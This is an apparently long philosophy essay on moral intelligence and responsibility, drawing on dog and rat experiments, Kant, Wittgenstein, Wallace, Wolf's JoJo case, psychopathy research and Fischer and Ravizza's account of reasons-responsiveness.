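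Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues, in *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, also tested dogs that could not see the experimenter. The dogs had to pull forbidden food out of a tunnel with a paw, and they hid the noise but not the sight of this. Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), however, found that dogs could avoid being seen by a person they could not see. The researchers first let the dogs explore a place with two plates of food, only one of which was in a person's line of sight. The dogs were then tested alone, with sounds suggesting that the person was nearby, and they stole from the plate that she could not have seen.

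Feuerbacher and Wynne recall the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 principle that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it does. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn by trial and error to open a garden gate by lifting the latch, though to visitors it looked like insight. The principle is a reason to try the simpler explanation first, but that explanation may still be wrong, and the results with the lamps and the plates are harder to explain by a learned response to open eyes.

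The outcome of this debate matters little to the question about theft, however. All these researchers write of dogs "stealing" food, but a command made the food forbidden, and none of the experiments required the dogs to work out whose it was. A dog that knew exactly what every human in the room could see would know a lot about its chances of getting caught, but it might not know that it was doing anything wrong.

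### The guilty look

Many owners think their dogs know that stealing is wrong, because of how the dogs look afterwards. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm, quoted in *Do dogs have a sense of guilt and shame?* (2019), calls himself a fanatical dog lover but thinks these owners are fooling themselves. In his view, dogs are affectionate, loyal and eager for approval but lack a conscience that internalizes rules.

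In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz tested the guilty look in 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then either gave the dog the treat or took it away, and told the owner, sometimes falsely, whether the dog had eaten it. Owners scolded their dogs if they believed the dogs had disobeyed and greeted them warmly otherwise. The dogs looked guilty when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the treat, and the look was strongest in dogs that were scolded but had not eaten it.

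This strongly suggests that the look is a response to an angry owner. It does not prove that dogs never react to what they have done, and owners often say the look comes before they have discovered anything. Julie Hecht and colleagues tested that claim in a 2012 experiment, described in Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* They recorded how each of 64 dogs normally greeted its owner. Then they established a rule that food on a table was for humans, and left each dog alone with the food. When the owners came back, the dogs that had eaten it looked no guiltier, on the whole, than those that had not.

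The look would be poor evidence about an adult too, because an innocent person may also look guilty when angrily accused. But we can also ask the adult what he did, and he may offer to replace the sandwich before anyone notices it is gone.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

The trained dog's behaviour conforms to the rule "don't take other people's food", but something can conform to a rule without understanding it, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. Someone who follows a rule does what it requires at least partly because they think the rule requires it.

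Kant also drew a narrower distinction, between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same fair price as everyone else because a good reputation is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires but lacks a moral motive. Unlike the dog, though, he has moral intelligence. He knows what cheating is, could spot it in a rival's accounts, and could cheat in a new way himself if it paid.

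In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein showed why it is hard to tell from behaviour which rule someone is following. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. When the teacher asks him to go on past 1000, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil says he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fitted the rule "add 2", but they also fitted "add 2 up to 1000 and then add 4". The dog's good behaviour in the kitchen likewise fits "don't take other people's food", "don't take food from the low table" and "don't take food when the landlady might notice".

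New cases can rule out some of these. But even a dog that behaved correctly in every new case we tried might only be disposed to behave that way. A person who follows a rule can also get it wrong by his own standards. He might take a sandwich, discover that it was not the one he had made, and see that he has made a mistake. Wittgenstein insisted that following a rule is different from thinking that one is following it, since otherwise nothing would count as getting the rule right. When the dog eats the sausage, the landlady can say that it has made a mistake, but it is much less clear that the dog has made one by its own standards, beyond getting a result it did not want.

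Wittgenstein thought that people ultimately follow a rule by going on as they have learned to, and that much of this learning begins with plain training. If they had to consult a statement of the rule, they could misread it, so they would need another rule for reading it, and so on. An honest lodger therefore need not recite the rule against stealing before leaving the sandwich alone. He follows it if he is ready to correct himself and others by it.

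### Tests that separate training from understanding

Philosophers and psychologists can test for this readiness by changing the case. The table below lists five such changes and the responses we should expect from a dog that has had only the landlady's training and from an adult who understands theft.

| Test | Example | A dog with training alone | An adult who understands theft |
|---|---|---|---|
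| Same wrong, new surface | A guest's sandwich is in an open suitcase upstairs | Holds back less, because the scene looks unlike the training | Sees that taking it would be theft |
| Same surface, no wrong | The food on the low table is the taker's own | Holds back until it gets a signal that it may eat | Eats it |
| No sanction in prospect | Nobody will ever find out | May take the food or leave it, depending on its training | May take it, but knows that it is theft |
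| Explaining the rule | Someone asks why the sandwich is off limits | Gives no explanation | Points out that somebody else made it or paid for it |
| Criticising the rule | The landlady forbids the lodgers to eat even their own food from the table | Obeys or disobeys, as it has learned to | Can object that the ban protects nobody's property |

The tests of a new surface and of a harmless look-alike are most useful together, because neither general caution nor general boldness is enough to pass both. A dog that had become nervous about food in general would leave the suitcase alone, but it would also refuse its own dinner on the low table. A bold dog would eat both its dinner and the guest's sandwich. To pass both tests, an animal has to extend its restraint to a scene that looks different and drop it in one that looks the same. The researcher must also avoid any familiar signal. If the landlady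 says "take it", or serves the dinner in the dog's usual bowl, the dog may be responding to the words or the bowl.

How someone behaves when they expect no punishment is limited evidence of whether they understand theft. The dogs in the lighting experiment took more food in the dark, but plenty of adults who understand theft also steal when they expect to get away with it. Solomon, Turner and Lessac's puppies left the meat alone for some time with nobody in the room, although they did not understand theft. We want to know whether the adult still thinks of the act as theft, and his behaviour may not show this.

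Asking for an explanation is more direct, but it is unfair to animals, which could in principle understand something they cannot put into words. Aunt Betty, who had lost her language to a stroke, would also have failed this test. A good explanation doesn't prove understanding either, because a child can learn to say "it's not mine" as a formula that pleases adults, and a language model can reproduce explanations from its training text. A questioner should therefore change the details and see whether the explanation changes with them, for example by asking the child whether she must still not eat the sandwich if it belongs to her.

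A person who criticises a rule shows that she can distinguish the rule from the reasons for it. The lodger who objects to the landlady's ban sees that it is stricter than protecting property requires. A dog might ignore the ban, but it would not be objecting to it. Criticism should not be required as proof of moral intelligence, though, because a deferential lodger who had never questioned a rule might still recognise theft in any form. Whether full moral agents must also be able to examine their rules and motives is a separate dispute.

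### People also learn through reward and punishment

One objection is that parents train children in much the same way. They scold children for grabbing a toy and praise them for giving it back, long before the children can follow an argument about property. If being trained with rewards and punishments shows that the dog does not understand theft, it would seem to show that adults who were raised this way don't either.

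Some adult moral responses look like the results of conditioning. Fiery Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013) draws on a distinction between two kinds of learning. In model-free learning, the learner attaches a value directly to an action, as in the formula for the dog, and keeps no record of why the action has that value. In model-based learning, the learner learns what leads to what and uses this to predict an action's results. Cushman suggested that people's reluctance to harm someone with their own hands comes largely from model-free learning. He and his colleagues had reported in 2012 on people who performed pretend acts of violence, such as hitting an experimenter's artificial leg with a hammer. Although these people knew that nobody would get hurt, they showed a stronger bodily stress response than people who only watched such acts or made similar harmless movements.

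Animals can learn in a model-based way too, so the distinction between model-free and model-based learning does not separate dogs from people who understand morality. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a certain food, and that food is then made sickening, the rat may press less without having to try the lever again. In the same way, the landlady's dog may well foresee that taking the sausage will lead to a scolding. That would make it a better planner, but a dog could plan around scoldings all its life without any idea that the food belonged to somebody.

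The difference, then, lies in what the learner's model represents. Railton argued in *Moral Learning* (2017) that people can acquire moral understanding from experience through general abilities, without a special inborn moral faculty. Children learn what causes what, and they learn how things go for others as well as for themselves by simulating other people's feelings. He thought that infants already form evaluations of people and actions that do not depend on their own point of view, and that this kind of learning can lead people to conclusions their community does not share.

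A child who learns like this also treats a scolding as evidence about what is wrong. Suppose the landlady's daughter is scolded for taking another child's ball. She notices that the other child is crying, that nobody minds when she plays with a ball he has lent her, and that her brother gets the same scolding for taking her crayons. She can work out what the scoldings have in common and apply it to things nobody has scolded her for, such as keeping the change from an errand. Later she may complain that one of the scoldings was unfair, because the ball was hers all along.

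A sceptic could say that the child is still generalising, only from one taking without permission to another instead of from one table to another. That may be right, in which case there is no sharp line between conditioning and learning a concept, and a being could have part of the concept of theft. But even on this account, the child now responds to whose the ball is and whether he agreed, which are the facts that make something a theft. Her training does not count against her understanding any more than years of drill count against a mathematician's. An adult who had learned only which acts get people into trouble would be no better placed than the dog to recognise a theft that nobody had ever punished.

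## Is moral intelligence necessary for full moral agency, and is it enough?

Suppose an adult who has learned only which acts get people into trouble starts work at Priya's café. He leaves the till alone because he has seen people lose their jobs over missing cash. When the manager asks him to help shorten the hours on the timesheets, he readily agrees, because he has never known anyone get into trouble for that. The waiters lose pay they had earned. If he didn't bother to think about the waiters, he deserves blame. But if he could not have worked out that this was stealing, even if he had tried, many people would hesitate to blame him.

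### The argument from fairness

R. Jay Wallace gave the best-known reason for hesitating in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). To hold someone responsible, he argued, is to hold her to moral demands and to be ready to feel resentment or indignation if she breaks them. She may then face reproach, coldness, demands for an apology and sometimes punishment, so we should hold people responsible only when it is fair to do so. Wallace thought it was fair only if the person had the powers to grasp and apply moral reasons and to govern her behaviour by them. Blaming someone who lacked these powers would be like failing a pupil on an exam in a language he never had the chance to learn.

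Together with the definitions of full moral agency and moral intelligence, Wallace's principle gives an argument that moral intelligence is necessary:

1. It is fair to hold someone to a moral demand only if she is able to grasp the reasons behind it.
2. A full moral agent is someone whom others can fairly hold to the whole range of moral demands.
3. That range includes demands that arise in situations unlike any she has met, such as the demand not to falsify a timesheet.
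4. Someone without moral intelligence cannot grasp the reasons behind demands of that kind.
5. Therefore, someone without moral intelligence is not a full moral agent.

The conclusion allows for partial moral agency. A person who understood why she must not take a purse, but could not apply that understanding to anything else, might fairly be blamed for stealing a purse.

Critics dispute the claim about fairness. One objection is that courts punish people who did not know they were breaking the law. But courts usually assume the defendant could have found out, and they also punish to deter other people, which has nothing to do with what the defendant deserves. Another objection is that some people are to blame for their own moral blindness. A factory owner might avoid thinking about how his workers live for years, until he can no longer see that he is cheating them. Wallace's principle can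 allow for this case, because it was fair to hold the owner to the demand to use his ability to see such wrongs while he still had it and neglected it.

### Blame as address

Gary Watson offered a different reason in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987). He thought that resentment and indignation are basically ways of communicating a demand. When the lodger who went hungry says "That was mine, how could you?", he wants the other lodger to see what he did and acknowledge it. Michael McKenna developed this idea in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), comparing blame to a turn in a conversation. The wrongdoer's act expresses an attitude towards other people, the blamer replies to it, and the wrongdoer can continue with an apology, an excuse or a justification. To take part, he has to be able to see his act as a theft or a betrayal. Semler quotes McKenna's requirement that a moral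 agent be able to "grasp or apply moral predicates". The landlady can change the dog's behaviour by shouting at it, but the dog cannot apologise, excuse itself or justify what it did.

People also blame the dead, and often blame the living without telling them. McKenna can answer that silent blame depends on spoken blame, much as silent thought in words depends on a shared spoken language. A dead father could also have understood his daughter's complaint when he wronged her. Defenders of the argument have more trouble explaining why blame that achieves nothing should be undeserved. Talking to a smug thief who will never listen is pointless, but people don't excuse him for that. Watson and McKenna could say that the thief won't listen, whereas the dog can't understand. But to explain why that difference affects what each deserves, they seem to need the claim that it is unfair to make demands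 someone cannot understand. The argument from address therefore probably depends on the argument from fairness.

### JoJo

Susan Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) describes a harder case, in which the wrongdoer is an adult. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. His father gives him a special education and lets him watch the daily business of government. JoJo admires his father and comes to share his values. When he takes over, he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him, and he feels no inner conflict. If he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

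Wolf used the case of JoJo to argue against the theory that people are responsible for any action that comes from their deepest values. JoJo's cruelty comes from his deepest values, yet Wolf doubted that he was responsible, because his upbringing had left him unable to see that those values were wrong. She concluded that responsibility also requires sanity, which she defined as the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong.

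JoJo may have some moral intelligence. He presumably knows the word "theft" and would apply it to a servant who took his watch. But when his soldiers seize a peasant's farm, he thinks he is collecting what belongs to him. He can recognize theft when he is the victim, but not in the very acts for which others want to blame him.

Readers also disagree about whether JoJo could have known better. He hears his prisoners plead every day, and some children of cruel parents come to reject what they learned at home. Someone who feels sure that JoJo is to blame may be assuming that he could have seen that his actions were wrong and chose not to. Wolf asks us to suppose that he could not, but this is hard to keep in mind while picturing a torturer.

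### Contempt without moral understanding

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert would blame JoJo even if he could not have known better. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued that someone who sees no force in moral reasons can still understand that an act will injure another person, and can judge that this is no reason against it. That judgement affects how others should regard him, however he came to make it. In *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), Smith pointed out that we often answer for attitudes we never chose. A man who forgets a close friend's birthday did not decide to forget, but his friend may reasonably take it as a sign that he cares little about the friendship. In *Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest* (2012), Talbert described blame as a form of protest. By blaming the wrongdoer, the victim refuses to accept that she should have to put up with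 the treatment, and her refusal makes sense even if the wrongdoer cannot understand it.

JoJo fits this account well. He knows that his prisoners are in pain and want to live, but gives this less weight than his own passing moods. It would be grotesque to tell a prisoner who resents him that she is being unfair.

A follower of Wallace can reply that the prisoner may judge JoJo to be cruel, hate him and fight him without holding that he deserves to suffer. Watson's *Two Faces of Responsibility* (1996) draws a similar distinction, on which an act can belong to a person because it shows what he is like, even if it would be unfair to make him suffer for it. If that is right, JoJo is open to moral criticism but not to the whole range of blame, and he is not a full moral agent. Scanlon and Talbert would say that this reply misdescribes blame, which they see as a response to the meaning of what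 someone did. They think such a response can be fitting even if the person could not have avoided giving cause for it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether blame is a burden that must be imposed fairly or a response that only has to be accurate about a person's attitudes.

Small children are a problem for the view that blame depends on attitudes alone. Suppose the landlady's three-year-old takes a boy's biscuit, sees him cry and eats it anyway. If she has judged that his crying is no reason to stop, she seems to be in JoJo's position, yet hardly anyone would blame her as they blame him. Talbert and Scanlon can answer that she has no settled judgement about what other people's interests are worth, since she may offer the boy her own biscuit a minute later. This answer is reasonable, but it makes blame depend on understanding again. A person can show contempt for other people's interests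 only if they understand those interests well enough to dismiss them. JoJo has that much understanding, though it falls short of moral intelligence.

Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, accepts much more of what the view implies about children. He builds on Nomy Arpaly's theory that praise and blame depend on whether a person acts from good or ill will. What he calls basic moral agency requires only the ability to have desires about other people's mental states, and he tentatively concludes that children have it at around 18 months. He can say this because he treats blame as a negative attitude that does not include punishment. He thinks a more demanding kind of moral agency, which requires the ability to justify one's conduct and improve one's character, appears no earlier than about three and a half. So even he does not count toddlers as full moral agents. The real challenge to the claim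 that moral intelligence is necessary comes from adults like JoJo, who understand other people's interests perfectly well but see nothing moral in them.

### Psychopathy and moral blindness

Many philosophers have thought that adults with psychopathy are real people of this kind. Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Researchers who study offenders usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which is scored out of 40, with 30 as the usual threshold. In *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Sackris traces the idea that these people are morally blind back to the eighteenth century. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who shaped the modern diagnosis, compared one patient to a colour-blind man because the patient could repeat moral words and say he understood them, but had no way of realising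 that he did not.

If Cleckley was right, such people lack moral intelligence, and we have to decide whether that exempts them from blame. If they instead recognise wrongs but do not care about them, moral intelligence may not be enough for full moral agency. Psychologists have tried to find out which is true.

In 1995 James Blair asked ten psychopathic men in a secure treatment facility the standard questions about whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Unlike the comparison group, six of them failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They said that breaches of convention would also be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them, which Blair had not expected. He suggested that the men wanted to look reformed in the hope of an early release.

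Blair traced the problem to the way children learn. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy*, he argued that a child learns that hitting is bad because the victim's distress is unpleasant to witness and so works as a punishment, and that people with psychopathy have severe difficulty learning this way. On this account, ordinary moral learning starts with conditioning much like the landlady's training of the dog, except that another child's tears replace the scolding. Blair and his colleagues found some support for this in 1997, when they showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men serving sentences for murder or manslaughter. Compared with other prisoners, the men had weaker skin responses to crying faces but equally strong ones to a snake or a shark's open mouth.

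If Blair was right, the argument from fairness exempts these men from blame, at least for causing distress. Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that some philosophers extend the exemption to many conventional rules. Jumping a queue is wrong partly because it upsets the plans of people who relied on the rule, and someone who could not appreciate that would miss most of what is wrong with it. But the answers of six men are weak evidence for all this, and they also fit the opposite theory, that the men regarded every rule as a moral one.

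Blair's result has partial support, so Sackris goes too far in saying that every attempt to replicate it has failed. In 2010, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam tested 115 male adolescent offenders. When they asked about the acts in the ordinary way, boys with high psychopathy scores drew the distinction as well as the others. When they changed the rules in the examples, the same boys drew it less clearly than boys with medium scores. This difference would justify at most a partial excuse.

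In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The offenders had to pick out that half, so they had no incentive to condemn everything to look virtuous. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. If they are right, the argument from fairness does not give psychopathic people a general exemption.

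Levy objects that the change made it a different task. Blair had asked the men for their own judgements, but these offenders could succeed by predicting what most people would say. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community calls wicked without believing that any of them are. Knowing that exactly half the acts belonged in each group also helped the offenders. Levy points out that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, and that those who scored high on the emotional traits of psychopathy did do worse.

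His objection is strong against the claim that these offenders hold moral beliefs, but less strong against the claim that they have moral intelligence. Someone who understood the pattern in other people's use of "wrong" well enough to extend it to a falsified timesheet would have moral intelligence, even if he privately thought morality was nonsense. But the acts on such lists tend to be familiar, and a proper test would have needed wrongs that the offenders had never heard anyone condemn.

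### Reviews of the evidence

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled the results of 23 studies, with 4,376 participants, that used tests other than the task about morality and convention. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, in which participants decide, for example, whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five people. Others used tests derived from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development to assess which reasons people think important in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife.

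Across all the studies, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). Psychopathy therefore accounted for roughly 2 per cent of the variation in moral judgement (0.14 squared is about 0.02). Even this may be too high, because the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. For tests of moral reasoning alone, the correlation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11), although the abstract calls it significant.

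The analysis has two limitations as evidence about responsibility. Most of the samples consisted of students or members of the public, few of whom would have been close to a diagnosis. Marshall and her colleagues also counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save five as a sign of deficit. A utilitarian philosopher might give the same answer after years of thought, and nobody would say she lacked moral concepts. The results are therefore evidence against a large deficit in moral reasoning, but they don't measure whether a person can recognise a wrong.

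Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Psychopathy Checklist (PCL) psychopaths dangerous, untreatable, and without conscience?*, a review of about 25 years of research on diagnosed offenders. Sackris quotes their finding that diagnosed psychopaths seem "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. The evidence on adolescents is less settled. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports a broad range of abnormalities in the moral reasoning of juvenile offenders, and suggests that adults may have matured or may simply be better at giving acceptable answers. But in the two adolescent samples that Marshall and colleagues included, participants with more psychopathic traits showed fewer signs of deficit.

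Sackris thinks that researchers have failed to find moral blindness because there is no separate faculty of moral judgement to damage. On this view, people use the same general abilities to judge acts, meals and clothes, so if dulled emotions impaired moral judgements, they should impair the others too. This goes too far, because a person may be insensitive to one of the many kinds of information that a general ability uses. The men who responded normally to sharks but weakly to crying faces would have no trouble choosing a shirt, but they might still miss part of what is wrong with cruelty.

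The evidence does not support the view that adults with psychopathy cannot recognise moral wrongs. Some may have a narrower difficulty in understanding why other people's distress matters. If most can recognise a wrong but still should not be fully blamed for committing one, they must lack some other ability.

### Recognising a reason and reacting to it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza described that further ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They held that a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and that responds to reasons. Responding to reasons involves both receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to choose and act according to them.

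Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. To be receptive, a person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can make sense of, and some of those reasons must be moral. A man who saw a reason not to steal £100 but none not to steal £1,000 would not meet this standard. Neither would a clever child or animal that responded only to rewards and threats. Reactivity requires only that, in some possible situation, the person would act differently because there was a good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza kept this standard low because people often see what they ought to do and fail to do it, and we don't usually excuse them for being weak.

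A man with kleptomania can have moral intelligence but lack control over whether he steals. He picks up a scarf in a shop, knowing that taking it would be theft and why theft is wrong. He wants to put it back, but he walks out with it. If his urge was so strong that he would have taken the scarf whatever reason he had to leave it, he had no control over the act. It would then be unfair to blame him as we would blame an ordinary shoplifter, even though nothing is wrong with his moral intelligence. So moral intelligence is not sufficient for full moral agency, which also requires control. Wallace's principle has the same result, since it requires the power to govern one's behaviour by moral reasons as well as the power to grasp them.

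But most real people with kleptomania would probably leave the scarf alone if a police officer were standing beside them. Fischer and Ravizza would then say that the man could have reacted to the moral reason too. They believed that reactivity is "all of a piece", so someone who can act on one good reason to do otherwise can act on any. Alfred Mele objected with the case of a man whose agoraphobia keeps him indoors. He would run outside if his house caught fire, but he can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door. It seems wrong to say that he could have gone to the wedding because he could have fled a fire. If Mele is right, control comes in degrees, and so does the blame a person with a compulsion deserves.

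### Knowing and not caring

Psychopathy is a less clear case, because a person who does not care about a moral reason may not be struggling against any urge. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reported in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did. The researchers concluded that these offenders know right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on that knowledge.

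Some experiments separate recognising from reacting by asking different questions about the same dilemma. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This looks like a gap between recognising and reacting, though the choices were imaginary and the participants were students, most of them women. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no link between criminal offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, but it did link different parts of psychopathy to different decisions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of work on moral dilemmas, describes an online experiment that asked some participants what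 they found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

Suppose a man knows that robbing an old woman is wrong but is unmoved by this and robs her, though he would have held back if a policeman had been watching. Fischer and Ravizza would hold him responsible, because he recognises moral reasons and can react to some reasons. Wallace would ask whether he has the power to act on moral reasons, and holding back for fear of the police does not show that he has. But ordinary wrongdoers are unmoved too. The lodger who ate the sandwich knew whose it was and didn't care, and we blame him for not caring. Indifference is therefore not an excuse in itself. It could excuse the robber only if he was unable to care, and we cannot tell from any of these experiments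 whether someone is unable to care or simply doesn't.

Levy argues that such a man deserves much less blame in either case. He accepts for the sake of argument Scanlon and Talbert's view that blame depends on the attitudes people express. He then follows Arpaly in grading those attitudes. An act has the most moral content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when he disregards moral reasons he is aware of, and least when he doesn't register them at all. In Levy's view, the psychopath knows the rules only as the anthropologist does. If he lived in a slave-owning society and failed to help hunt down an escaped slave, he would be ignoring a local rule for his own convenience, and we would not blame him for that. From his own point of view, he is doing the same thing when he robs someone, because he takes the rule against robbery to be a local rule too.

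Levy adds that some psychopaths barely understand what a person is. He cites evidence that they have trouble imagining their own past and future. One prisoner said he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Someone who cannot think of himself as having a life to plan may not understand that he is ruining someone else's life. Another psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug.

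Talbert could use that remark as evidence for his own side, because treating a human being like a bug very clearly expresses contempt. The robber also differs from the man who ignores the slave hunt in that he can see that the woman in front of him is frightened, whether or not he regards her fear as a moral reason. Levy would answer that the robber does not see her fear as we do, so the argument would again be about what the person is able to understand.

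Levy limits his claim to those who have these deficits, and he accepts that psychopaths who can carry out plans over years may deserve more blame. The diagnosis alone therefore doesn't settle how much blame someone deserves, though lawyers have used it as if it did. According to Sackris, the defence in Brian Dugan's 2009 death-penalty case called Kent Kiehl, later one of Aharoni's co-authors, who told the jury that emotion does not necessarily inform a psychopath's choices as it does other people's. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that courts must stop letting the diagnosis shape legal outcomes. A jury that followed his advice would have to ask what the particular defendant could recognise, and whether he could have acted on it.

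## What moral capacities have experiments found in animals?

Researchers can only watch what an animal does when its neighbour is in pain, gets better food or loses food to a thief. They can't ask it whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, as James Blair could ask his prisoners. Most of the behaviour they see has more than one explanation. A monkey that stops pulling a chain when doing so hurts a neighbouring monkey may care about the other monkey, or may just find its screams unpleasant.

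The experiments also look for different capacities. An animal that wants another to stop suffering has concern for others. An animal that protests when it gets less than it is used to has expectations about its own treatment. Neither animal needs to be able to judge how one animal has treated another when it is not affected itself. People often make such judgments. When Priya tells a friend about the timesheets, the friend can call the manager a thief, even though she has never worked at the café. An animal that could not make such judgments would at best be like the child who says "steal" only when someone takes something from her.

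The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that animals probably lack this kind of judgement, though Andrews describes him as holding that morality requires empathy and reciprocity, and that many species have primitive versions of both. In a passage from 2013 that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he was "reluctant to call a chimpanzee a 'moral being'" because he saw little evidence that animals judge actions that do not affect them directly. He thought that human moral emotions can be detached from a person's own situation and concern good and bad more abstractly. He and Jessica Flack had earlier credited other primates with a "protomorality". According to Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, they believed that full morality also requires people to internalise rules more deeply, take up other people's perspectives more readily, and debate issues in words.

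### Pain and rescue

In 1959 Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then exposed them to the pain of a rat in the next cage. According to the summary of his paper, *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, any initial drop in pressing soon disappeared as the rats got used to their neighbour's pain. Church then gave some of them six one-second shocks, each straight after the other rat had been shocked for 30 seconds. From then on they pressed far less whenever the other rat was in pain, and the effect was still measurable ten days later. Rats that had received no shocks did not slow down, and rats shocked at unrelated times slowed down less. Scientific American's *Evidence Implies That Animals Feel Empathy* gives a more favourable account, reporting that the rats stopped pressing when they saw their neighbour receive a shock and calling this remarkable.

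The rats had apparently learned to take the neighbour's pain as a warning, much as the landlady's dog takes "leave it" as a warning of a scolding. Church treated the drop in pressing as a measure of anxiety. His results are better evidence that the rats feared for themselves than that they were concerned for others, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his experiment among those in which animals went without food after learning that taking it would shock a companion.

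Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris came closer to testing concern in 1964. They taught rhesus monkeys to pull two chains for food, then connected one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey in plain view. Ten of the 15 monkeys switched to the harmless chain. One went hungry for five days and another for twelve because they stopped pulling either chain. Monkeys were more likely to avoid shocking the other animal if they knew it or had been shocked themselves.

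Unlike Church's rats, these monkeys could control whether their neighbour suffered. They may have wanted to spare it, but they may also have found its reaction more unpleasant than hunger. To tell these motives apart, a researcher could let the monkey leave. An animal that only wanted to escape the screaming would leave and eat somewhere quieter, while one that cared about its neighbour would have a reason to stay and stop the shocks.

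Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, measured how much food rats would give up to avoid shocking a neighbour. Each rat could get food from two levers, but the one it preferred began to shock the neighbour as well. On average the rats then used that lever less, though individuals varied a lot, and rats that had experienced pain before avoided it more. They still cut back when the harmful lever gave twice as many pellets as the other, but not when it gave three times as many. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever gave no food. Female rats in that version shocked their neighbours more often than males did.

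As the title of the 2020 paper suggests, the neighbour's pain worked as an unpleasant consequence that the rats learned to avoid. Blair thought children learn not to hit in the same way, from seeing the other child cry. If he was right, rats may have one of the ingredients of human moral learning. But a rat could learn to avoid every lever that made its neighbour squeal and still not recognise a wrong that causes no obvious distress, such as falsifying a timesheet.

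Rats will rescue a distressed companion, which looks more like kindness than not pressing a lever does. In *Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* (2015), Sato, Tan and colleagues put one rat in a pool of water and its cagemate in a dry compartment next door. The dry rats quickly learned to open the door and let the wet one out, and rats that had been in the water themselves learned faster. When both rats were dry, only one rat in eight opened the door, according to Discover's *Rats Forgo Treats to Rescue a Distressed Cage Mate* (2015). When the rats could open a door to either their companion or a treat, they usually freed the companion first.

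A rat might free its cagemate because it wants company. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred releasing a wet rat to releasing a dry one, as Sato and colleagues would predict. But further experiments showed that the rewards of contact with the released rat and being near the pool kept this preference going. Silberberg's group had already cast doubt on similar experiments in which one rat frees another from a tube. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, a 2016 review, reports that the free rats took much longer to open the door when the trapped rat came out into a separate area. They also kept trying the door when it never opened.

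Other results are hard to explain by a wish for company. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a 2021 review, describes a three-chamber version of the soaking experiment in which rats released a wet rat into a chamber where they could not join it. *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats on an anxiety-reducing drug opened a container to get chocolate but did not open one to free a trapped companion. A rat that only wanted company should have opened both, unless the drug also made company less attractive. The result suggests that a rat helps only if its companion's distress upsets it. If so, the rat may be helping in order to calm itself, and the same doubt applies to Masserman's monkeys.

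Rats may also perform some rescues out of habit. The 2021 review describes rats that had learned to free their companions and kept opening the containers just as readily when they were empty. These experiments give some evidence that rats are concerned for others, but none rules out every selfish motive.

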